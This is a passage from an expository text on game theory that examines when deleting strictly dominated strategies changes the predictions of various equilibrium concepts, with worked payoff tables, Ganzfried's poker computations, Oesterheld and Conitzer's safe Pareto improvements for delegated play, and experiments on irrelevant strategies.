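Top strictly dominates Middle. Suppose the device tosses a fair coin and recommends Middle with Left on heads and Bottom with Right on tails. Ann expects 9.5 if she obeys, 5 if she commits to Top or Bottom, and 4 if she commits to Middle. Bob expects 10 if he obeys and 5 if he commits to either column. These recommendations therefore form a coarse correlated equilibrium, although Ann would rather switch to Top after hearing "Middle". Deleting Middle removes this equilibrium.

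### Players who make small mistakes

Perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, assumes that nearly rational players occasionally choose the wrong strategy. An equilibrium is perfect if each player's strategy remains a best response when the others make mistakes, for some pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink towards zero. Mistakes can include strictly dominated strategies, so deleting these strategies first can change which equilibria are perfect.

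In the following symmetric game, the numbers are the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **Second** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **Third** | −9 | −7 | −8 |

Second strictly dominates Third. If both players choose Second, each gets 0 and neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a player who intends Second plays First by mistake with probability *ε* and Third with probability *η*. The other player then expects *ε* − 9*η* from First and −7*η* from Second, so Second is a best response whenever *ε* is at most 2*η*. This condition holds when the two mistakes are equally likely, however rare they are, so the equilibrium is perfect.

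Once Third is deleted, a player who intends to play Second can only err by playing First. Against First, First gives 1 and Second gives 0, so even the smallest chance of a mistake makes First the better choice. Both playing Second is still a Nash equilibrium of the two-by-two game, but it is no longer perfect. The example adapts one in Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), where the last number is −7 instead of −8, so Third is only weakly dominated.

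Strict deletion can also create perfect equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Top strictly dominates both other rows. Bob is indifferent if Ann plays Top, so his choice depends on which mistake he thinks more likely, and both Top with Left and Top with Right are perfect. If we delete only Bottom, the one remaining mistake, Middle, favours Left, and Top with Right is no longer perfect. If we then delete Middle, Ann can't make a mistake and Top with Right becomes perfect again. Deleting only Middle first would have left Top with Right as the only perfect outcome.

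Myerson's own refinement, proper equilibrium, requires players to make a costlier mistake far less often than a cheaper one. It fixes the first example. When both players intend Second, playing Third costs about 7 and playing First costs almost nothing, so Third must be much the rarer mistake. First is then the better choice, and both playing Second is not a proper equilibrium with or without Third. But proper equilibrium has the same weakness in other games. Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*, give this one:

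| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 3 | ½, −1 | ½, 4 |

Left strictly dominates Centre. Once Centre is deleted, the only mistake Bob can make when he intends Left is to play Right, and Middle is Ann's best row against Right. Middle with Left is therefore the only proper equilibrium of the reduced game.

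This equilibrium is not proper in the full game. If Ann plays Middle, choosing Centre by mistake lowers Bob's payoff by 2 and choosing Right lowers it by 3, so properness requires Centre to be far more likely than Right. Ann then does better with Top, which gives her 1 against Centre. But if she switched to Top, Bob would prefer Right to Left. The conflict disappears only if Centre and Right lower Bob's payoff by the same amount, since their relative likelihood is then unrestricted. This requires Ann to play Middle with a probability between 4/5 and 5/6. So deleting Centre replaces all the proper equilibria of the full game with one that was not proper in it.

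With three players, perfection also depends on mistakes being independent. In a game that Koriyama and Núñez take from Eric van Damme, Bob and Carol each have one good strategy and one strictly dominated one. Ann gets 1 from either of her strategies, T or M, if neither Bob nor Carol errs. If exactly one errs, T gives her 1 and M gives 0. If both err, T gives 0 and M gives 1. Two independent mistakes are much less likely than one, so only T is compatible with perfection. Deleting the dominated strategies removes these mistakes, so Ann no longer has a reason to prefer T, and M also becomes part of a perfect equilibrium.

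Koriyama and Núñez prove that, whatever the order of deletion, at least one perfect equilibrium of the reduced game is also perfect in the original game. But one has to return to the original game to find out which.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost, and regret

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, treats mistakes as a regular part of behaviour, whose probability need not shrink to zero. Players choose better strategies more often but choose every strategy with positive probability. In the usual version, the probability of a strategy is proportional to *e*^(*λU*), where *U* is its expected payoff given how the others actually play, and *λ* measures how sensitive players are to payoffs.

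A small game from Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, shows how much a dominated strategy can matter:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bottom strictly dominates Top. Deleting Top makes Right better than Left for Bob, so iterated deletion leaves only Bottom and Right. Suppose instead that both players make mistakes with *λ* = 1. Top always gives Ann 1 less than Bottom, so she plays it with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or about 27 per cent. Bob therefore expects about 27 from Left and 0.73 from Right, and almost always plays Left. If we delete Top first, he expects 0 from Left and 1 from Right, and plays Right 73 per cent of the time.

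The reduced game leaves out a mistake that has a large effect on Bob's payoff. Ann makes it often in the full game because it lowers her own payoff only slightly. The difference between the two games' predictions shrinks as players become more careful. Once *λ* exceeds the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, Ann plays Top less than once in 101 times, and Right becomes Bob's more likely choice in the full game too.

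Halpern and Pass used this game to show that deleting a dominated strategy first can change the result of iterated regret minimisation. A player's regret is the difference between the payoff received and the best payoff available against what the others actually did. Iterated regret minimisation keeps the strategies whose largest possible regret is smallest, then repeats the comparison among the strategies that remain. Bob's largest regret is 1 if he plays Left, which occurs when Ann plays Bottom, and 100 if he plays Right, which occurs when she plays Top. So he plays Left and Ann plays Bottom, an outcome that iterated deletion rules out. If Top is deleted first, Bob's largest regret from playing Right falls to zero, so he plays Right instead.

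The reason differs from the one for quantal response. Regret minimisation assigns no probabilities to the opponent's strategies, so in the first round a strategy that Ann has no reason to play counts as much as any other. This suits a player who wants to do reasonably well whatever happens, and deleting strategies first defeats that purpose.

The traveller's dilemma shows the difference on a larger scale. Suppose two people name whole numbers from 2 to 100. Each receives the lower number, except that if they differ, the person who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The first round of regret minimisation keeps 96 to 100, each with a largest regret of 3, and the second keeps only 97. As in the earlier version of the game, repeated deletion leaves only the lowest number, and regret minimisation then has nothing left to choose from. (Halpern and Pass write that no strategy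 here is strictly dominated, but some mixture strictly dominates 100.)

Halpern and Pass cite an experiment by Becker, Carter and Naeve, who invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit a strategy. Of the 45 who named a single number, 33 named 95 or more and only 3 named 2. Against all the submissions, 97 earned the most, an average of $85.09, and 2 earned the least, an average of $3.92. Most of these experts did not act on common belief in rationality, and an analyst who began by deleting strategies would have removed 97.

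### Reducing the wrong game

Even when deletion doesn't change a solution concept's answer, that answer is wrong if the payoff table leaves out part of the situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating because it gives a player 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if the other defects. One round of deletion leaves both players defecting.

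Now suppose the same two people play again and again, and value a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff in this one. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. Consider the plan of cooperating until someone defects and defecting for ever after. If both follow it, each earns 3 in every round. A player who defects now gets 4 in this round and at most 2 in every later one. Following the plan is at least as good if

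3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/2. The threat is also credible, because once both players expect defection for ever, neither gains by cooperating.

It is correct to delete cooperation from the one-round table, but wrong to delete it from every round of the repeated game, where a strategy is a plan that can respond to earlier moves. When *δ* is at least 1/2, the cooperative plan is a best response to itself. Always cooperating is also a best response to that plan, since it too earns 3 in every round. A best response can't be strictly dominated, even in a game with infinitely many plans like this one, so neither plan is strictly dominated. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

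### Deletion as preparation for a computer

Since deletion preserves Nash equilibria, it can shrink a game before a computer searches for them. In games that unfold over time, however, deleting a dominated plan may not shrink the tree of possible moves, because other plans may use the same moves. Ganzfried therefore deletes individual actions. An action is strictly dominated at a decision point if some mixture of the other actions there gives a higher expected payoff against every opposing strategy that allows the decision to arise, with the player's choices everywhere else held fixed.

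An action can be strictly dominated even if the plan that uses it is only weakly dominated. In an example from Hillas and Kohlberg, Ann can stop, which gives her 2 and Bob 5, or continue. If she continues, Bob chooses between L, which gives her 4 and him 1, and R, which gives both of them 0. R is a strictly dominated action because Bob gets less from it whenever he has to choose. The plan to play R is only weakly dominated, because Bob gets 5 from either plan if Ann stops. Ann stopping and Bob planning R is a Nash equilibrium, and deleting R removes it.

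This is consistent with Ganzfried's theorems. No Nash equilibrium uses a strictly dominated action at a decision point that play reaches, but an equilibrium may rely on one elsewhere, as Bob's does, so the method can lose equilibria. It cannot create any, because every equilibrium of the reduced game extends to an equilibrium of the original.

He tested it on a simplified two-player form of Texas Hold'em poker. Both players first put in compulsory bets, the larger of which is called the big blind. After seeing two private cards, the first player either bets everything or folds. If the first player bets, the second calls or folds. There are 169 strategically distinct starting hands, and a hand is settled once deletion leaves only one action for it.

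| Chips per player, in big blinds | Hands left for the first player | Hands left for the second player | Rounds of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84 | 73 | 1 |
| 5 | 45 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A simpler test would delete an action only if its best possible result were worse than the worst possible result of another action. With stacks of 8 big blinds, this test deletes nothing. For example, folding a pair of aces always loses 100 chips, while betting everything may lose 1,600. Yet folding aces is strictly dominated, because betting everything has a higher expected payoff over the cards dealt, whichever hands the opponent calls with.

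Deleting strategies first was not essential in this game, since a linear program can solve the full game directly. It matters more in games with three or more players, where equilibria are much harder to find. Ganzfried reports later work in which an algorithm found an equilibrium of a three-player game in under 3 seconds after dominated actions were removed, but could not solve the full game in 24 hours. In some games, however, deletion leaves many actions that no Nash equilibrium uses, because nothing dominates them.

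### Rules that respect restriction

A solution concept can also be required to tolerate the deletion of strategies. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, July 2026) studies rules that select a set of plausible strategies for each player in a two-player game and in every smaller game obtained by restricting it. Its inheritance condition, described earlier, requires plausible strategies to remain plausible when the players discard only implausible ones. This condition leads to rationalisability if each plausible strategy must also be undominated, and to Nash equilibrium under a stronger rationality condition.

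The stronger condition requires a single belief under which all of a player's plausible strategies are best responses, whereas rationalisability allows a different belief for each strategy. In Bernheim's game, for example, b₁ and b₃ are both rationalisable, but no belief confined to Ann's rationalisable rows, a₁, a₂ and a₃, makes both best responses.

To see why equilibrium follows, we delete only Bob's implausible strategies. Ann's plausible strategies remain plausible by inheritance, so they are all best responses to one belief *q* about Bob's plausible strategies. Deleting only Ann's implausible strategies instead gives a belief *p* about her plausible strategies to which all of Bob's plausible strategies are best responses. As mixed strategies for Ann and Bob respectively, *p* and *q* form a Nash equilibrium because each uses only best responses to the other. For generic payoffs, the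 plausible strategies are exactly those used in some Nash equilibrium.

The argument shows what a suitable rule must look like, but not that one exists. Brandl and Brandt give a game for which none does:

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r₁** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **r₂** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **r₃** | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **r₄** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

Without r₄, iterated deletion leaves only r₁ with c₁. Without r₃, it leaves only r₂ with c₂. Restricting Ann to r₁ and r₂ removes one implausible row from each of these games, so by inheritance both c₁ and c₂ are plausible for Bob. But playing c₁ with probability 3/5 and c₂ with probability 2/5 gives him 1.8 against r₁ and 0.8 against r₂, while c₃ gives him 2 and 1. Since c₃ strictly dominates this mixture, no single belief makes both c₁ and c₂ best responses. The conditions therefore conflict, even though the full game has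 only one Nash equilibrium.

This conflict does not arise in zero-sum games with generic payoffs. Every restricted game then has a unique equilibrium, and the only rule that meets both conditions selects the strategies used in that equilibrium, without specifying their probabilities. The result does not extend directly to three or more players, because two players may hold different beliefs about a third, or a player may treat the others' choices as correlated.

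Some simple rules do not satisfy inheritance. One is to choose a best response to the belief that all of the opponent's strategies are equally likely, which is one version of the first step in level-*k* reasoning. In the guessing game with payment by distance and *p* = 2/3, the average of the numbers from 1 to 100 is 50.5, so a player using this rule guesses 34. If we first delete every number above 67, the average falls to 34 and the guess to 23, because the deletion in effect adds one round of reasoning.

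Brandl's other paper of July 2026, on correlated equilibrium, compares games in a different way. Under one of its conditions, adding or removing a copy of a strategy must not change the recommendations, except that the copies may share the original's probability in a fixed ratio. Under another, a pattern of recommendations that is acceptable in two games must also be acceptable in a game whose payoffs are a weighted average of theirs. Under a third, a strategy must not be recommended if another pure strategy strictly dominates it. Brandl proves that correlated equilibrium is the only solution concept that meets these conditions, gives a recommendation in every game, and satisfies two technical requirements, continuity and convexity.

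If copies of a strategy may share the probability in any way, they can carry different information about what the other players will do, and correlated equilibrium no longer qualifies. Coarse correlated equilibrium does qualify if the ban on dominated strategies is replaced by a weaker rule, that a strategy must be recommended if it strictly dominates all the player's others. This is why coarse correlated equilibrium could recommend Middle to Ann in the coin-toss example, where no row dominated both of the others.

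### Which concepts tolerate deletion

The table covers strict deletion in finite games. "Unsafe" means that the reduced game can give a different answer, not that it always does.

| Solution concept | Safe or unsafe | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisability, with correlated or independent beliefs | Safe | Dominated strategies are never best responses, and restoring them gives no player a better reply |
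| Nash equilibrium | Safe | Players never use dominated strategies, and some survivor is at least as tempting as any deleted strategy |
| Correlated equilibrium | Safe | The same argument applies after each recommendation |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Unsafe | Players who commit in advance may have to follow a dominated recommendation |
| Iterated admissibility | Unsafe | A dominated strategy can break a tie between an opponent's strategies |
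| Perfect and proper equilibrium | Unsafe | Players allow for dominated strategies as possible mistakes |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Unsafe | Players choose dominated strategies with positive probability |
| Iterated regret minimisation | Unsafe | The worst case may involve an opponent's dominated strategy |
| Level-*k* reasoning from random play | Unsafe | The starting point is an average over all strategies |

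## Assuming that deletion leaves actual play unchanged

Deleting strictly dominated strategies from a finite game leaves its rationalisable outcomes unchanged. If the game has several such outcomes, as Bernheim's does, this theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach. We can assume that the same players would reach the same outcome in the reduced game as in the original, but this is a stronger claim and doesn't follow from the theorem.

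In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use the term "outcome correspondence" for an assumption that links the outcome of one game to the outcome the same players would reach in another. This assumption lets people choose between two games even if they cannot predict the outcome of either.

In their setting, each of several principals appoints a delegate to play a game. By default, the principals tell the delegates to play it as well as they can. They can instead agree on a substitute game, in which the delegates choose from fewer strategies and pursue different payoffs. The substitute is a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the default. It is strict if some principal also has a chance of doing better.

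In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, delegates who play once will both defect, which gives each principal 2. If both principals allow only cooperation, each gets 3. This comparison is easy because deletion leaves a single outcome in the original game. When deletion leaves several outcomes, the comparison requires an outcome correspondence.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or send only its leader. This gives four strategies: demand with the military (DM), refrain with the military (RM), demand with the leader (DL) and refrain with the leader (RL). A country with an army can invade one without. Aliceland's delegate chooses the row.

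| | RM | DM | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

DM and RM each strictly dominate both DL and RL. Against the four columns, RM gives Aliceland 1, 0, 5 and 5, and DM gives it 2, −3, 5 and 5. RL gives only −5, −5, 1 and 0, and DL gives −5, −5, 2 and 1. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Bobbesia. Deleting DL and RL for both countries leaves this game:

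| | RM | DM |
|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

DM and RM are each the best response to the other, so nothing more can be deleted. All four outcomes are rationalisable, including the war that follows if both countries play DM. In each of the two pure equilibria, one country gets the desert. In a third equilibrium, each country plays DM with probability 1/4, and the chance of war is 1/16.

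The countries could avoid war by agreeing that both will play RM, but a country that would otherwise have won the desert would then get 1 instead of 2. They could also agree to draw lots between the peaceful outcomes. But to know whether this was better than the default, each would have to estimate how likely its delegate was to win, lose or go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the countries cannot or will not make these estimates.

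Their solution is to forbid both delegates to raise an army and tell them to pursue the following payoffs:

| | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|
| **RL** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

The delegates must treat a clash between two leaders as if it were a war. A contract could achieve this by paying them according to the table. The clash is harmless to the countries, which each get 1, as in the original game.

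The substitute has the same payoffs as the reduced game, with DL in place of DM and RL in place of RM. Suppose the delegates would play the reduced game as they would play the original, and the substitute as they would play the reduced game. The outcomes then correspond as follows, with the payoffs that the countries actually receive:

| Original outcome | Payoffs | Substitute outcome | Payoffs |
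|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 |

Both countries gain 4 if the delegates would have gone to war, and otherwise nothing changes. The countries can therefore agree to the substitute without knowing which row of the table applies. For example, if the delegates would have played the mixed equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

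The artificial payoffs are essential because they make the clash as bad for the delegates as a war, which preserves their original bargaining problem. If the delegates had to choose between DL and RL with the countries' true payoffs, DL would strictly dominate RL, since it gives 1 instead of 0 against DL and 2 instead of 1 against RL. Both would play DL and each country would get 1, which is a loss for a country that would otherwise have won the desert.

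Neither country would disarm alone, because an army earns 5 against an unarmed opponent. Each country must therefore make its instruction apply only if the other gives the same one, and otherwise have its delegate play DM. A country that abandons the arrangement then faces DM and can get at most 0. The substitute never gives it less than 0, so it cannot gain by leaving. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a general version of this result for principals who submit computer programs that can read one another. Any safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium between such programs, provided the default gives each principal at least the payoff the others could hold them to.

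### Two assumptions about the delegates

The first of the argument's two assumptions is that the delegates never play a strictly dominated strategy, and that removing one does not change what they play. It can be applied repeatedly, so it covers every round of deletion. It is stronger than the claim that dominated strategies are irrational, because it also requires that their presence not affect the choice between the others.

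The second assumption is that the delegates play isomorphic games in the same way if neither game contains a strictly dominated strategy. Two games are isomorphic if, after relabelling the strategies, each player's payoffs in one game equal a positive constant times their payoffs in the other, plus a second constant.

Two games may match in more than one way, and the assumption requires the delegates to follow only one of the matches. In rock–paper–scissors, replacing Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock gives the same game. If the delegates had to follow every match, a delegate who played Rock would also have to play Paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the choice of match does not matter to the principals, because if one match leaves them all at least as well off, so do the others.

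The restriction to games without dominated strategies prevents another contradiction. Suppose both players in one copy of rock–paper–scissors can also resign, and a player who resigns pays the opponent $10 if the opponent plays Rock. In a second copy, the payment is due if the opponent plays Paper. The only way to match the strategies of the two copies pairs Rock in the first with Paper in the second, so without the restriction the delegates would have to play Rock in the first copy exactly when they play Paper in the second. But deleting the option to resign leaves the same game in both cases, so by the first assumption they play Rock in one copy exactly when they play Rock in the other.

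One objection to the second assumption is that names and settings can affect play, as they did when two people had to find each other in New York. Demanding a desert with an army may feel different from demanding it without one, even if the payoffs match. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the decision should be part of the game's description, and they assume that there is no such context. The mathematics holds under that assumption, but anyone who applies the result has to check that the change of setting is irrelevant.

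### A book of recommended moves

To show that the two assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate owns a book. Each page describes a game without strictly dominated strategies and recommends a move to the book's owner. Every game without strictly dominated strategies is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page. All the books describe the same games.

Before playing, a delegate deletes strictly dominated strategies until none is left. The delegate then finds the matching page and plays the strategy that corresponds to the recommended move. If the game matches the page in several ways, all the delegates use the same fixed rule to choose one.

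These delegates satisfy the first assumption because of order independence. Deleting a dominated strategy does not change the final reduced game, so both versions of the game lead to the same page and the same moves. The delegates satisfy the second assumption because isomorphic games also share a page.

The books can recommend any moves, including ones that do not form an equilibrium. If both delegates' books recommend demanding the desert, the original game ends in war and the substitute ends in a clash of leaders. In matching pennies, where a fixed recommendation would seem odd, the printer can choose the recommended moves at random before printing the books.

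The same construction would fail with weak dominance. In the earlier game where M weakly dominated both T and B, deleting T first left Bob with only R, and deleting B first left him with only L. If deleting weakly dominated strategies never changed play, Bob would have to play both R and L in the original game. The first half of the assumption would also be doubtful, because a weakly dominated strategy can be a best response, so a rational delegate might play it.

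Oesterheld and Conitzer consider only dominance by pure strategies, but say that any form of dominance would work if its result does not depend on the order of deletion. They also suggest an assumption for duplicates, which are strategies that can be swapped without changing any player's payoff. Deleting one of two duplicates should not matter, even though a delegate might have played it, and both would then correspond to the one that remains.

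### Changing only one delegate's instructions

Sometimes only one principal has to change their instructions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Temptation Game, Ann's delegate can give in to a temptation (T), such as stealing from a resource that Bob's delegate manages, or refrain (R). Bob's delegate can control access to the resource tightly (C) or leave it free (F).

| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
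| **R** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

T strictly dominates R, and C is Bob's better reply to T, so the default gives Ann 1 and Bob 2. If Ann allows her delegate only R, Bob's delegate prefers F, and both principals get 4. This improvement depends only on the first assumption, because deletion leaves a single outcome in both games.

In a more complicated version, each delegate must also choose one of two projects. The delegates do better if they choose the same project, but their principals prefer different ones. If Ann's delegate steals and Bob's keeps tight control, the payoffs are (2, 4) if both choose the first project, (4, 2) if both choose the second, and (1, 1) otherwise. If Ann's delegate doesn't steal and Bob's leaves access free, the payoffs are (3, 5) if both choose the first project and (5, 3) if both choose the second. If they choose different projects in this case, Bob gets 2 and Ann gets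 3 or 2, depending on who chooses which.

Each of these outcomes is better for both principals than the corresponding one with theft. But Ann's payoffs have changed unevenly, which might affect the project the delegates choose. So she forbids theft and tells her delegate to pursue the old payoffs of 2, 4 and 1. Bob's payoffs have all risen by 1, so his delegate needs no new instructions. The choice of project is now isomorphic to the original one, and by the two assumptions the delegates resolve it the same way.

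Ann could instead commit her delegate to the second project, which she prefers. In the journal version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that Bob might retaliate against a commitment that forced an unfair result on him. He has no such reason to retaliate against a change that is certain to benefit him as well.

Requiring safety can mean giving up a higher average payoff. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, deletion removes an outcome that gives each principal 3. The remaining outcomes include one that gives them 4 and 0 and another that gives them 0 and 4. If the delegates would reach each of these two half the time, each principal would average 2. Always imposing the deleted outcome would raise both averages to 3, but it isn't safe, because one principal would otherwise have got 4.

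The principals may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. If the Demand Game had another unarmed strategy that let Aliceland annex the desert when both leaders used it, the two countries would prefer different substitutes. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can still benefit by accepting whichever safe improvement the others want.

### Chains of correspondences

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the method to anyone who decides which game other people will play, such as a friend of the players or someone who designs their rules. It treats an outcome correspondence as a constraint that lists the pairs of outcomes two games can have together. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every case that satisfies all the constraints. "Good" can refer to the preferences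 of whoever chooses the game, and need not mean good for every player.

Reversing a correspondence produces a new one. Two correspondences between the same games can be combined by keeping only the pairs that both allow. A correspondence from one game to a second can also be chained with one from the second to a third, giving a correspondence from the first to the third. In the Demand Game, the chain runs from the original game through the reduced game to the substitute.

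In one of their examples, Alice and Bob could play any of three versions of Chicken, a game with two pure equilibria like the reduced Demand Game. In the first version, Alice has an extra strategy that is strictly dominated. The second omits that strategy. The third is the second with the strategies renamed and each payoff doubled and then increased by 4. Combining the correspondence between the first and second versions with the one between the second and third shows that the third is better for both players than the first, whichever equilibrium they would have reached in the first, and even if they would have reached none.

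With arbitrary correspondences, checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A single case that satisfies every constraint but makes the supposed improvement worse refutes the claim and is easy to check, but confirming the claim requires ruling out every such case. A fast general method would also solve NP-complete problems. The problem remains this hard even if the games are small and the correspondences include those from the two assumptions above.

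The simple rules can also fail to yield conclusions that follow from the constraints. Suppose four games each have possible outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and no two of the games can have the same outcome. These constraints are impossible to satisfy because four games would need four different outcomes. But the rules involve at most three games at a time, and any three of these games can have different outcomes, so applying the rules never produces a contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer adapt Ugo Montanari's example to show that the rules can fail to identify a safe improvement even when the constraints are consistent.

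The rules miss nothing if the correspondences are max-closed. Correspondences are max-closed if each game's outcomes can be ranked so that whenever a correspondence allows *x*₁ with *y*₁ and *x*₂ with *y*₂, it also allows the higher of *x*₁ and *x*₂ with the higher of *y*₁ and *y*₂. The ranking need not match anyone's preferences. The four games above fail under the ranking 1, 2, 3 because their constraints allow 3 with 1 and 1 with 3 but not 3 with 3, and no other ranking works either.

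To see why max-closedness is enough, suppose the rules yield nothing new and still allow outcome *a* in one game with outcome *b* in another. For each remaining game, we take the highest outcome the rules allow with *a* and the highest they allow with *b*, and choose the lower of the two. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that these choices, together with *a* and *b*, satisfy all the constraints. So every pair the rules allow can occur, and a computer can check a finite list of games in polynomial time.

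The correspondences for deletion and for isomorphic games are max-closed, if the assumption about isomorphic games is loosened slightly to cover games that match in several ways. The correspondences from two further assumptions are also max-closed. One of these assumptions is that players reach a pure Nash equilibrium whenever one exists, which Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves find questionable in games with several equilibria.

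The other assumption concerns games where two players each choose High or Low. For example, each player might get 8 if both choose High and 7 if both choose Low. If they choose differently, the one who chose High gets 0 and the other gets 4. Suppose the payoffs change in ways that only make High more attractive, and both matching outcomes remain equilibria. The assumption is that a player who would have chosen High still does, while one who would have chosen Low may choose either.

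Checking a given list of games is easier than finding an improvement. A principal can construct infinitely many substitute games by restricting the strategies and changing the delegates' payoffs. Deciding whether any of them is a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, even with only the original two assumptions. The hard part is fitting the reduced game into the original so that every outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for everyone.

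### A dominated strategy that changes the choice

It is easy to describe a player who violates the first assumption. In this symmetric game, the numbers are the payoffs of the player who chooses the row:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both A and B strictly dominate C. If C is deleted, a player who thinks the opponent equally likely to choose A or B expects 2 from A and 2.5 from B, and so picks B. If C is kept, a player who thinks the opponent equally likely to choose any of the three strategies expects 13/3 from A and 5/3 from B, and so picks A. Two players who reason this way get 2 each in the reduced game and 4 each in the full one, although neither plays C.

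A less crude belief can also make A the better choice. If a player thinks A and B are equally likely, the probability of C only has to exceed 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

A player who is certain that the opponent is rational assigns zero probability to C, so this particular shift cannot occur under common belief in rationality. But deleting C can still change how people play, even when no one is irrational or doubts anyone else's rationality. Both players choosing A is an equilibrium with or without C, and so is both choosing B. If people are used to coordinating on A when C is available and on B when it isn't, each has good reason to follow the custom.

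The Demand Game is less vulnerable to the first problem. DM and RM both earn 5 against an unarmed opponent, so the chance that the opponent foolishly disarms is no reason to prefer one to the other. If the delegates nevertheless played the two games differently, the substitute would still prevent war, since it allows no armies, but it might leave one country worse off. For example, if the delegates would have given Bobbesia the desert in the original game but gave it to Aliceland in the substitute, Bobbesia would get 0 instead of 2.

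### What experiments find

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990), in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, rejected the hypothesis that dominated strategies are irrelevant. They studied symmetric games with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. Their subjects reached equilibria, though not always the best one, and changing the payoffs against a rival's dominated strategy could change which equilibrium they reached. In the table above, those payoffs would be the 9 and the 0 in the last column.

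In the working-paper version, Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987) suggest an explanation. Players may at first give some probability to meeting a cooperative opponent, even if cooperation is dominated, and then adjust their expectations until they reach an equilibrium. The dominated strategy influences their initial expectations, and so which equilibrium they reach. *Equilibrium selection in coordination games*, a theoretical paper, gives an example in which strictly dominated strategies lead players to an equilibrium that is both riskier and worse for everyone than another.

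Later experiments tested a different mechanism, which psychologists first found in individual choices. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one alternative, but not clearly worse than another, tends to make people choose the alternative that beats it. Arad, Bachi and Maltz (2023), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Strategies*, illustrate how this could affect a game between two bus companies. Each company chooses between an express line and a line that stops in small towns. They earn more if they choose different lines, and the express then earns the most. One company could also run a village line, which always earns slightly less than the town line. Nobody should choose the village line, but its presence may draw attention to the town line.

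Arad and colleagues had 238 students play games of this kind, without feedback until the end. In four of the basic games, the players had to coordinate on one of two equilibria, and four others had only one equilibrium. In the coordination games, giving one player an extra, dominated strategy made that player more likely to choose the strategy that dominated it. The opponent also more often chose the best response to the dominating strategy, so the pairs reached the corresponding equilibrium more often. In the games with one equilibrium, the added strategy had no detectable effect.

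This suggests that the students used the dominated strategy as a cue and did not simply find the better option more attractive. Doubts about rationality cannot easily explain the opponents' response, because the added strategy gave an opponent the same payoff whatever that opponent chose. But the evidence for the players who received the extra strategy is modest. If choices of the dominated strategy count as choices of the other alternative, the effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level in a one-sided test.

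Arad and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Amaldoss and colleagues (2008), who likewise gave only one player a dominated strategy. That player chose the dominating strategy more often, but the opponents seemed to take this into account only when they played repeatedly and saw the results.

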